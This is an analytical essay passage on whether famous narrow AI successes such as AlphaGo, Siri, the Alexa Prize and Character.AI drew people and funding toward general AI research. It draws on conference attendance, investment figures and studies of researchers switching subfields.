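Michael Cook, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London who builds systems that design games, wrote in a 2021 paper that attention to successes such as AlphaGo brought research on AI for games more funding, press coverage and influence with governments. He wrote that laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI chose games partly because they posed hard research problems and partly because they gave "clear demonstrations for legislators and investors". Cook also found 28 papers with military funding or co-authors in five years of two games conferences, more than half of them from the last of those years.

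For *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) asked game-AI researchers why they did their work. Cook contacted 114 authors of papers from two 2021 conferences, asked them to pass the survey on to their co-authors, and received 27 responses. Cook first asked an open question about a recent paper. About half of the respondents mentioned personal interest, and nobody mentioned commercialization. Respondents then rated possible motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, at 4.7, and commercialization the lowest, at 1.93. Among those under 30, commercialization averaged 1.5.

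The survey can't establish whether this is true of AI as a whole. If it were, it would count against the idea that newcomers came for the money. Cook calls the numbers anecdotal because there are so few of them, and people who care about a subject are probably more likely to answer questions about it. Cook also suspects that some respondents were reluctant to admit to wanting money. More importantly, the respondents were still publishing research on games in 2021, and they explained why they did that work, not why they had entered AI. Someone who took up AI for a high salary would probably have joined a company and not been among the authors surveyed. Senior AI researchers were leaving universities for industry at the time, as Cook notes, so many people with commercial motives would have left before the survey.

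Cook's account fits Jin and colleagues' finding that recognition draws people to the winning topic. Volunteers rebuilt AlphaGo's successor as a free program called Leela Zero and donated the computer time to train it, much as hobbyists had once written chess programs. But by 2022, according to Cook, games were no longer the main area of AI research in which large companies invested.

### What carried over

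In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaGo as the start of modern AI, a view DeepMind has a commercial interest in promoting. He writes that AlphaGo's match showed that AI had the techniques to begin tackling real scientific problems, and that AlphaGo still informs the company's work on general AI. The claim is partly right, but AlphaGo's components differed greatly in how they were used afterwards.

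The combination of self-play, neural networks and tree search carried over best to problems that resemble games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game that rewarded using fewer steps, and for some matrix sizes it found methods better than the best known. AlphaProof applied a similar approach to mathematics, where a proof checker can verify whether a proof is correct. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both are strong examples of a narrow success whose method advanced work on other problems.

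AlphaFold, which won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, drew less on AlphaGo than its name suggests. Its 2020 version learned mainly from known protein structures and didn't use AlphaGo's self-play or tree search. AlphaGo's makers brought to biology mostly experience with large neural networks, a budget, and a willingness to attack famous problems. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence for the value of Google's purchase of DeepMind than for the value of a Go program.

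The chatbots that came closest to general AI got most of their breadth from training on enormous amounts of text, and their network design came from research on translation. Developers added reinforcement learning later, and work on Atari games contributed to that step. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the games to test a way of training programs by having people judge which of two attempts was better. A few years later, OpenAI used the same idea to make its language models follow instructions. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics and programming. AlphaGo's tree search was harder to transfer. Inspired by AlphaGo, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search for its reasoning model R1 but abandoned it in 2025, partly because there are far more ways to continue a text at each step than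 there are moves in Go.

All of this is a direct technical benefit, and hardly any of it depended on the match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in private in October 2015, and DeepMind published its design in January 2016. Other researchers could have built on the paper even if Lee had declined to play.

The match itself added the indirect benefit, which is smaller and harder to find. It led South Korea's government to add new money equal to about a quarter of the amount it announced, and probably led China's to add some too. Both governments already had AI programs. Much of the Korean money went to companies' priorities or to relabeled old projects, and the talent shortage lasted for years. There is little evidence that the public money either harmed or much helped work on general methods in either country.

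Google's purchase of DeepMind did far more for general AI, since it paid hundreds of researchers to work on general methods for years. The purchase also came two years before the AlphaGo match, and the buyers understood the research. Fame may even have hurt DeepMind. After Go, the company spent years on the video game StarCraft II while OpenAI made faster progress with language models, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to catch up.

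## Voice assistants and companion chatbots

Voice assistants and companion chatbots became everyday products, whereas few of the millions of people who followed AlphaGo's match had any use for a Go program. Apple's assistant Siri grew out of a large public research project, but its success gave little back to research. The founders of Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had worked on language models at Google. They left to start the company and returned to Google nearly three years later with about 30 of its researchers.

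### From CALO to Siri

In 2003 DARPA began its Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, led the part called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). According to *Artificial Intelligence*, SRI's page on the project, more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions spent five years working on assistants that could reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with surprises. Even if it only organized meetings and email, an assistant with these abilities would have been much closer to general AI than a chess program is.

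The usual cost figure is $150 million, but SRI has given that sum both for CALO alone and for PAL as a whole. SRI's first award for CALO was $22 million, according to its *75 Years of Innovation*. If 300 researchers shared the full $150 million over five years, each received about $100,000 a year, enough to pay for much of their time. DARPA committed this money years before Siri was a product, so Siri's popularity can't have attracted it.

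SRI set up a separate company, Siri, Inc., in 2007. The company raised $24 million from investors, Apple bought it in April 2010, and Siri appeared on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, according to SRI's *Siri*. Neither side disclosed the purchase price.

The product's design and some of the people behind it came from the research. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, co-founded the company. Its chief scientist, Didier Guzzoni, had worked with SRI while writing a doctoral thesis at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Guzzoni's design represented each task as a tree of concepts with small rules attached. If a user says "book a table for two tonight", the word "table" matches the restaurant tree, "two" fills in the number of guests, and "tonight" fills in the date. The branch for the kind of food is empty, so the program prompts the user for it and then passes the request to a booking service.

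The first Siri worked along these lines. As with expert systems, engineers had to start again for each new kind of task, because a tree built for restaurants didn't work for taxis. CALO had a more ambitious goal, an assistant that learns on the job, but little of that seems to have reached Siri's users.

In Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), an interviewer suggested to SRI that $150 million was a lot for taxpayers to spend on technology that was now inside Apple. Norman Winarsky of SRI replied that such acquisitions were a natural outcome of how SRI creates companies. Taxpayers did get other benefits. The US Army used the PAL program's work in its planning software, according to SRI's *A research project that developed an enduring personalized cognitive assistant*, and SRI made many of the program's learning tools available to other researchers,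 according to web3.lu's *PAL*. These benefits came from the research project and didn't depend on iPhone sales.

Siri's popularity did much less to advance the field. Apple's AI staff published almost nothing until the end of 2016, when the company relaxed its secrecy, probably to attract academics. Apple had moved Siri's speech recognition to neural networks in 2014, but other researchers had already shown that neural networks worked for this task.

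Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 and said in 2018 that more than 10,000 people were working on it and the devices that ran it. Most of them worked on products, though, and neither Alexa nor Apple's Siri developed into a leading general model. When Amazon rebuilt Alexa in 2025, it relied partly on Anthropic's Claude, and in January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini as the basis for the models behind the next Siri.

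Some of the people who worked on Alexa did go on to work on more general AI. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, took charge of a new AGI team at Amazon in 2023 that built the company's Nova language models. But Prasad was an experienced speech researcher before joining Amazon, so Alexa didn't bring him into the field.

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon also paid for university research through the Alexa Prize. In five contests between 2016 and 2023, student teams built "socialbots" that chatted with Alexa customers about films, sports and the news. Amazon wanted the teams to advance AI through "generalizable methodologies" such as continuous learning and reasoning, according to Amazon's *Alexa Prize*.

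Unlike the Loebner Prize, the Alexa Prize paid its contestants in advance. In 2016 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to ten teams $100,000 each. The winners would share $500,000, and their university would get another $1 million if their program could keep up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. By the fourth contest, each of nine teams received $250,000, according to *Alexa Prize Grand Challenge 4 Awarded to Team from Czech Technical University* (2021). The three prizes added $650,000, so more than three-quarters of the $2.9 million total went to teams whether or not they won.

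Serious laboratories therefore had a reason to enter. Amazon received applications for the third contest from universities in more than 15 countries. The University of Washington won in 2017; the University of California, Davis, in 2018; Emory University in 2020; the Czech Technical University in 2021; and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2023.

The early winners relied heavily on hand-built conversation. Washington's program collected news and curious facts and introduced them according to strategies the students had written. Emory's program made remarks about invented experiences, then asked about the user's own. It earned an average rating of 3.81 in the final, ahead of second-place Stanford's 3.17 (Emory NLP, *Alexa Prize Winner 2020*, 2020). In Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition*, an adviser to one team in the next contest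 described a system that used logic to imitate the inferences people make in conversation.

These programs were much better than the Loebner entries, but the incentive was similar. Customers rated the conversation they had just had, and careful scripts earned higher ratings than experimental methods that might fail. Amazon seems to have noticed the problem. For the fifth contest, it added a scientific innovation prize, which Amazon Science said was meant to let teams study the fundamentals of conversation more deeply. Stanford won this prize and received $250,000, as much as the overall winner (*UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards*, 2023).

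By then ChatGPT was holding long conversations without scripts. Amazon held no sixth socialbot contest. In its next student competition, in 2025, teams attacked and defended AI programs that write code. Nobody appears to have won the $1 million prize for a 20-minute conversation. Amazon reported that every team fell short in 2017, and the challenge was still open after the 2018 contest.

The contest's more lasting contribution may have been to students' careers. Ari Holtzman, a member of the 2017 Washington team, later led the work on nucleus sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word. Suppose the four most likely words have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With a threshold of 90%, the program keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 80%, and picks among those three at random. This avoids both the dull repetition of always taking the most likely word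 and the nonsense that results from occasionally taking a very unlikely one. Developers of general language models adopted the method widely.

It is unclear whether the contest gave Holtzman the idea, and he was already a doctoral student in language processing. His teammate Maarten Sap became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Abigail See, who led Stanford's 2020 team, went to DeepMind. Members of the Czech team started a company that makes conversational characters. Of the 11 students on Emory's winning team, six were working on doctorates and only three were undergraduates or in a combined degree. The undergraduates are the most likely to have been new to the field. For the others, the prize mostly paid for research training they would have received anyway, perhaps on a different subject.

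### A companion built on a general method

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He also led the team that built LaMDA, Google's conversational model, according to MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal*. Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, left in October 2021 to found Character.AI after Google declined to release a chatbot they had developed.

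On Character.AI, users write a short description of a character, such as a fictional hero or a sympathetic friend. The software places this description before the conversation, and a language model predicts what the character would say next. The same model can play any character because it was trained on a large and varied body of text. Character.AI sold a narrow product, companionship, but trained its own models with the same general method used for other chatbots.

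In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI that valued the company at $1 billion. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had no revenue, but its founders talked of "personalized superintelligence". Its venture funding eventually reached $193 million, according to BTW Media. The product's popularity thus helped pay for research on language models. But ChatGPT had come out a few months before the investment, and investors might have backed the founders, two leading language-model researchers, whatever they were selling.

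The product also gave the company a strong reason to make its models cheaper to run, since its users chatted for hours and mostly paid nothing. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word, a language model keeps a cache of intermediate results. The cache grows with the conversation and limits how many people one chip can serve. Character.AI shrank it in three ways:

- Within each layer of the network, the parts that look back over the conversation share one set of stored results.
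- Five out of every six layers look back only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and the sixth covers the whole conversation.
- Neighboring layers share their caches.

In June 2024 the company reported that it was handling more than 20,000 requests a second and had cut its serving costs 33-fold since late 2022. The techniques behind these savings would help any language model, so demand for companions did stimulate some work on general methods, although Shazeer had already proposed the first technique at Google in 2019.

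### The return to Google

In August 2024 Google hired both founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology. Thirty of the company's about 130 employees, all from the research team, went with them to work on Gemini, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

The deal cost Google about $2.7 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*. Little of this was new money for research. Investors received about two and a half times the share price that had valued the company at $1 billion, so if every shareholder got the same terms, the shares accounted for about $2.5 billion. The founders presumably received a good part of that for their own shares.

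Google made Shazeer a technical lead on Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to CRN's *Google Puts Character.AI Co-founder On Gemini*. Fortune (2026) reports that De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Their contributions are harder to establish. In December 2024 Google released its first Gemini model trained to reason at length before answering, and Shazeer helped present it. OpenAI had released a similar model three months earlier, so Google would almost certainly have built one without him.

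Character.AI's companion chatbot may have influenced the design of Gemma 3, an open model that Google released in March 2025. Gemma 3 and Character.AI's models both use five layers that attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens for each layer that attends to the full context. This could be a coincidence, because Google's previous Gemma model already alternated between short-range and long-range attention.

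This is the clearest route from a companion product to general AI, yet the product brought few people, if any, into the field. Shazeer and De Freitas had already built conversational models at Google before they left. The product could have brought at most about 30 others to Gemini, and few of them are likely to have been new to AI, because companies that train language models mostly hire people who already know how. Some of Character.AI's young users may yet take up AI because of it, but a 16-year-old who tried it in 2023 would be only 19 now.

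After leaving Google, the founders kept developing language models at Character.AI, with a smaller budget but more freedom to release the results, so the move only partly diverted their talent. Google lost their help for nearly three years, including the period when ChatGPT was released and Google rushed to respond.

Stanford's Christopher Manning, who had advised the university's Alexa Prize team, praised Shazeer's ability but wondered whether he was 20 times as good as other people. Google was apparently willing to pay him on that basis. In June 2026, less than two years after the deal, Shazeer left for OpenAI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026) to research methods of building models (Chang, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to work with him since the company began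 ten years earlier (Moyo, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, 2026), so demand for Shazeer's talent predated Character.AI. Dean and Vinyals left Google in August to found a start-up (Constantin, *Google DeepMind shakeup*, 2026).

### Character.AI after the deal

Character.AI never earned enough from its customers to cover its costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media found in a court declaration by the company's chief executive. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, or about $166 million for the year, which was more than the company raised in its 2023 investment round. In 2025 it cost $10 million a month. Monthly revenue peaked at $2.8 million from subscriptions and $5.3 million from all sources.

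From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay. By then it was adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so most of the computing money presumably went to running conversations. Even if some staff did research, research could have received only a small share of the spending.

Lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users added to Character.ai's costs, but the company admitted that its business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The company also lost talent, as many employees quit over doubts about its future.

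Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale of its assets because the company held children's conversations (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, so even in its best month, revenue was only about 25 cents per American account.

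At an auction in December, a newly formed company bid over $32 million for Character.ai's app, brand and models, and Disney bid $20 million for a license and certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The app's buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. If the court approves both sales, they will raise about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

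Koebler calls the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. In the 1980s, Schank feared that failed expert systems would make investors more cautious, and this bankruptcy may yet do so. It did little direct harm to work on general methods, because the researchers had left two years earlier.

### Who pays for research in the companion market

Companion apps have many users but modest revenue. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 revenue-earning companion apps in August 2025, with 220 million downloads in total, and expected them to take in more than $120 million that year. The top tenth of the apps earned 89% of the revenue. That would leave about $13 million for the other 300 or so, or roughly $44,000 each. This is far too little to train a competitive language model, so most of these companies have to use models built by others.

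The companion market has continued to appeal to developers. In November 2026, three weeks after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, Everything-PR's *AI Girlfriend Marketing* (2026) still described the category as fast-growing. Its examples include the companions in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. A company that already has a general model can add a companion at little extra cost, which makes it harder for a company that sells only companions to earn enough to pay for research.

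Companion chatbot companies that rent a model add to its developer's revenue. Those that use open-weight models, as Character.AI did after 2024, usually pay the developer nothing and instead pay the owners of the chips that run the models.

Investors have put far more into companion companies that trained their own models. Inflection, which made a supportive chatbot named Pi, raised $1.3 billion, according to BTW Media. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, whom it later put in charge of a team working on superintelligence. Suleyman had also co-founded DeepMind, so this money, too, supported people who were already in the field.

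The Chinese company MiniMax kept both its companion app, Talkie, and its research team, and it has released general models that compete with those of larger laboratories. According to the prospectus for its January 2026 stock listing, Talkie and its Chinese version brought in about a third of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. But MiniMax spent more than three times its total revenue on research and development, so even in this case investors paid for most of the research.

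## The growth of AI research since 2012

The language models behind companion chatbots came out of the largest inflow of people and money that AI has ever had. That inflow began with a narrow success in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest for labeling photographs. It made far fewer mistakes than its rivals. AlexNet could only sort pictures, but its method, deep learning, soon also worked for speech, translation and Atari games. The transformer followed in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a transformer, in November 2022, and two months later about 100 million people were using it.

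The years since ChatGPT show how a very large inflow of talent and funding affects a field. Because language models are not narrow, this period can't tell us whether narrow successes cause such inflows. AlexNet is a better example of a narrow success, though at first it impressed researchers much more than the public.

### The size of the inflow

The longest attendance record comes from NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts attendance at around 600 in 1987, the conference's first year, and about 35,000 in December 2026. NeurIPS (2025) lists 1,676 attendees in 2012, 13,000 in 2019 and about 26,400 in 2025.

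Earlier growth gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the boom. Attendance rose by about 4% a year from 1987 to 2012, and by 11% a year in the last two of those years. At those rates, the 2025 conference would have drawn between 2,900 and 6,700 people. Actual attendance was four to nine times as high. AlexNet's fame can't explain the whole difference, because cheap graphics processors would have drawn people to neural networks anyway.

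The inflow also began before ChatGPT. Attendance grew by 34% a year from 2012 to 2019, when few people outside the field had used a language model, and by about 23% a year from 2022 to 2026.

Research output grew more slowly than attendance at NeurIPS, which rose tenfold. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI papers in computer science grew by a factor of 2.5, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Many of the additional NeurIPS attendees were presumably engineers, recruiters and students who published little.

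These totals understate the pressure on the leading conferences. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 and 7,896 in 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 (ICLR, 2026).

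Stanford HAI reports that private investment in AI companies reached $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. Mergers, stock offerings and purchases of minority stakes bring the total to $581.7 billion, 40 times as much as in 2013. Companies put about $1 billion into AI in 1985, or roughly $3 billion in today's prices. The 1985 figure also includes what companies spent on their own AI departments, but differences in definition cannot explain such a large gap.

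Total investment rose unevenly, falling by 44% between 2021 and 2023 even though ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period. Attendance at NeurIPS dipped from about 17,100 in 2021, when the conference was online, to 15,400 in 2022, but reached 19,800 by 2024. A short slump in investment does not necessarily drive researchers away.

A larger share of this money went to general methods than in the 1980s, because investors wanted a general product. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both develop general models, raised $53 billion in two funding rounds in 2025, or 15% of that year's private investment. Much of that money pays for chips and for answering customers' questions, but the same chips can run experiments. Publicly funded researchers had far less to spend. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 through 2024. Private investors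 put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

### Who changed fields

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues published the most detailed study of how researchers moved between subfields of computer science. They collected 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and followed the 3.7 million authors who had written at least two. They sorted the papers into AI, theory, and systems (which covers subjects such as networks, databases and security). They assigned each author to the subfield of most of their papers each year, and counted a move when that subfield changed in the author's next active year. Of the 918,862 moves, 53.81% were into AI.

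This figure covers all 36 years, not just the boom, and people also left AI during that time. About 494,000 moves ended in AI and 424,000 ended in systems or theory. Many of the moves into systems or theory must have been out of AI. If all of them were, AI's net gain was only 70,000 moves. However, Lu and colleagues report that AI gained more people than it lost in every year.

Their definition of AI is also broad. It includes papers on fuzzy logic, banknote recognition and QR codes, so some of the people who "moved into AI" may never have worked on anything like a general method. By this definition, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Stanford HAI, which uses a different classifier, puts the share at 40.9% for 2024.

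Lu and colleagues estimated how the probability of switching into AI varied with several traits at once, including prior status. They measured status by ranking authors each year by number of papers and averaging each author's earlier ranks. The probability peaked at the 82nd percentile. The study's coefficients imply that the odds of switching were 56% higher at this peak than for the least prolific authors, but only 7% higher than for an author in the middle. When the researchers measured status by citations instead, the fitted odds rose with status across the whole range. The safest conclusion is that people with low status were the least likely to switch.

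The study also puts the peak at "age 31.8" and describes the typical mover as mid-career. The supplement defines age as years since an author's first publication, though readers will probably take it as a person's age. Someone who first published at 25 would be almost 57 at the peak, which is late for mid-career.

The calculation also controls for how long the author has been in the current subfield, which matters more than age. Each additional active year in one subfield lowers the odds of moving by about 18%, while each additional year of academic age raises them by at most 8%. A database researcher who has stayed with databases for thirty years is therefore unlikely to switch, despite being near the peak age. Veterans who changed subfield recently are more likely to switch again.

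The study doesn't count an author's first subfield as a move, so its 918,862 moves leave out students who started in AI because of AlexNet or ChatGPT. Its evidence is about experienced recruits, who probably need less training than students but face the penalty that Hill and colleagues found for changing direction. When they leave, their old subfields lose that experience, and AI depends on some of those subfields for its chips, networks and databases.

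### Whether the ideas are running out

Lu and colleagues worry more about what AI researchers work on than about who joined the field. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, those frequent in it but rare in others. They counted how many papers shared each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances. The coefficient was flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

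A hypothetical field with four keywords illustrates the size of this change. If the keywords appear in 12, 18, 26 and 44 papers, the coefficient is 0.26, and it rises to 0.33 if they appear in 9, 16, 25 and 50. The most popular topic grows from 44% of the total to 50%, and the least popular loses a quarter of its papers. The field narrows noticeably, though the smaller topics survive. Citations also became more concentrated, with their coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

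Some of the rise could come from the way the measure works. As the number of papers grows, common keywords accumulate large counts while new ones enter with a count of one, so the coefficient can rise even if nobody's interests change. Researchers have also used chatbots to help write many recent abstracts, which has probably made the vocabulary more alike. But the coefficient began to rise in 2017, long after output started growing and five years before ChatGPT, so neither explanation is likely to account for all of the rise.

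The study's boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the field's ideas faster than the one before. The study uses nouns to represent ideas. A noun becomes active when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stops being active after three years below that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The total number of active nouns followed a curve that rises and levels off, but eventually fell below it both times, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer.

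Nouns are a crude proxy for ideas. This method would miss the transformer's central innovation, a new use of "attention", because computer scientists had already been using that word for decades. The curves are even weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues fitted each period separately with a formula that has six adjustable numbers, but the period from AlexNet to the transformer has only about six yearly counts, and such a flexible formula can fit almost any six points. The final decline may also be partly an artifact, because the researchers took their data in December 2025, when databases had probably not yet indexed all of that year's papers. They say it is too early for a firm conclusion about language models.

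They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology after two advances, AlphaFold and a form of electron microscopy. But a breakthrough can restore variety as well as reduce it. AlphaFold produced fewer new ideas than the microscopes had, and it revived many old ones by letting researchers study proteins whose structures nobody had been able to determine.

The narrowing of AI research to transformers helps general AI if transformers can be developed into it, because the effort concentrated on them then contributes to general AI on an enormous scale. If transformers lack something essential, the field has been neglecting the research areas where it might be found.

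### Newcomers and peer review

The inflow also burdened peer reviewers, who usually rate their confidence in their own assessments. Lu and colleagues gathered 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and rescaled each conference's confidence ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 5. On this scale, the ratings fell from 3.9 to 2.9.

This procedure could have lowered the average somewhat even if no reviewer felt less sure. At a conference where ratings run from 1 to 5, a rating of 4 becomes 3.75. At a small workshop where nobody chose a rating below 2, the same 4 becomes 3.33. All the reviews from before 2021 come from ICLR, and dozens of other meetings, many of them small, enter the data from 2023 on. Lu and colleagues found declines both at AI conferences and at others, but their data for the others start only in 2023.

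A reviewer with low confidence isn't necessarily ignorant, either. An expert may be unsure about a paper that combines two specialties, and a beginner can be confidently wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest a mismatch between papers and reviewers as one explanation.

ICLR has published more direct evidence about newcomers. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR explains that about 20% of the submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that did have a committee member among the authors. A paper from this group thus had roughly three-eighths of the usual chance. (The percentages must be approximate, since they imply more rejections without review than the 779 that ICLR counted for the whole conference.)

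This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring q, the output of a recruit compared with that of an established researcher, and it is not far below the 0.5 in the invented example. It is still a rough guide, because some of these authors were established researchers from other disciplines, the organizers thought many of the papers excellent, and acceptance is only a forecast of a paper's value. Software also did more of the work than people did on some of the submissions. ICLR's organizers complain of "paper-shaped objects" that AI tools produce for users who can't check the claims.

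Reviewing seems to take little of established researchers' time. In 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for ICLR, or about four each. That is more reviews than Lu and colleagues had for nine years of conferences. Assuming five hours per review, each person spent about 21 hours, or 1% of a working year. Reviewing for three such conferences would take 3%, less than the 5% loss in the invented example. The damage to quality may be worse. ICLR's organizers found reviews apparently written entirely by language models, and submissions that cited papers that don't exist.

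For 2027, ICLR will limit each author to 20 submissions, only one of which may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. Several conferences also require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues warn that the review requirement could narrow the field further, because prolific authors would judge a larger share of submissions and favor papers like their own.

They tested the idea in a simulation of 100 scientists, five of whom submit about ten times as many papers as the rest. As the link between submitting and reviewing got stronger, the accepted papers clustered more tightly around the tastes of those five. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulation measures a paper's quality by how close it is to its author's expertise, but the simulated reviewers penalize distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as distance from that expertise. Authors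 with huge numbers of submissions are also rarer in reality than the 5% in the simulation. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026.

### Chollet's diversion argument

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI, probably by five to ten years. He said OpenAI had led the major laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and its success had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by drawing everyone to language models, which he did not think were on the path to general AI. He said the field made faster progress in 2015 or 2016, with a thousand times fewer people, because researchers were exploring more directions.

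His technical argument was that a language model is a very large curve fitted to its training data, so it does well on problems that resemble the data and badly on really new ones. He had designed a set of puzzles called ARC to expose this weakness. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy.

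Chollet preferred to search for a short program that reproduces all the examples. Two or three examples can be enough to find the right program, but as programs get longer, there are soon too many to try them all. With 50 basic operations, there are about 300 million programs of five steps and nearly 100 quadrillion of ten. Chollet therefore wanted a neural network to suggest which programs to try, much as AlphaGo's policy network suggested moves. He thought that building this search was the hard part and that too few people were working on it.

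Chollet attributed the neglect of ARC to how badly existing methods did on it. In his view, researchers take up a test after somebody has made a first breakthrough on it, because they can then try to beat the result. He and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, announced a prize fund of more than $1 million for solving ARC and required winners to publish their solutions.

Good evidence supports the complaint about secrecy. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, whereas in 2020 about as many developers released their code as withheld it. Companies contributed to 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024. OpenAI was hardly the only cause, since any company with a valuable model has a reason to keep its methods from competitors.

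Chollet's numbers are much less convincing. Attendance at NeurIPS was about five times as high in 2024 as in 2015, not a thousand times. He also said that open publication had ended within the previous four years, so even if all progress had stopped at once, the delay by then could have been at most four years. He must have meant that the field would eventually have to turn back and lose more years doing so.

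The field has not had to abandon language models so far. In March 2025, Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC puzzles, designed to show what language models lacked. They reported that May that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 3%. Eighteen months later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

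Chollet was right that larger models alone would not be enough. Developers got these results partly by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had told Chollet that optimists expected to add something like this within a couple of years and thought it would be fairly easy. Chollet doubted it would be easy and replied, "That's an empirical question so we'll see." OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later.

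The missing ingredient therefore came from a company at the center of the boom, which could afford the experiments. Reinforcement learning predated the boom in language models. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that breakthroughs draw on ideas from outside the dominant approach, though in this case the boom did not stop anyone from using them.

More recent evidence also counts against the idea that the dominant approach is exhausted. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn from large amounts of data. The evaluation group METR calculated from this record that prediction errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR explains in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that established formulas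 for the benefits of larger models had suggested a slowdown. The record comes from one company and tests its models on the company's own code, but it would be hard to explain if the field were running out of ideas.

This evidence counts against Chollet's claim that language models led away from general AI, but it doesn't prove that concentrating on them was the fastest route. Nobody can observe the field that would have existed if investors had spread their money more widely, and that field might have discovered reasoning models earlier.

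### How much the crowd contributed

Fast progress during a boom doesn't show that the people it attracted caused the progress. If models had improved mainly because companies trained them on more chips, money would have mattered much more than people. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing went into training Anthropic's Claude models.

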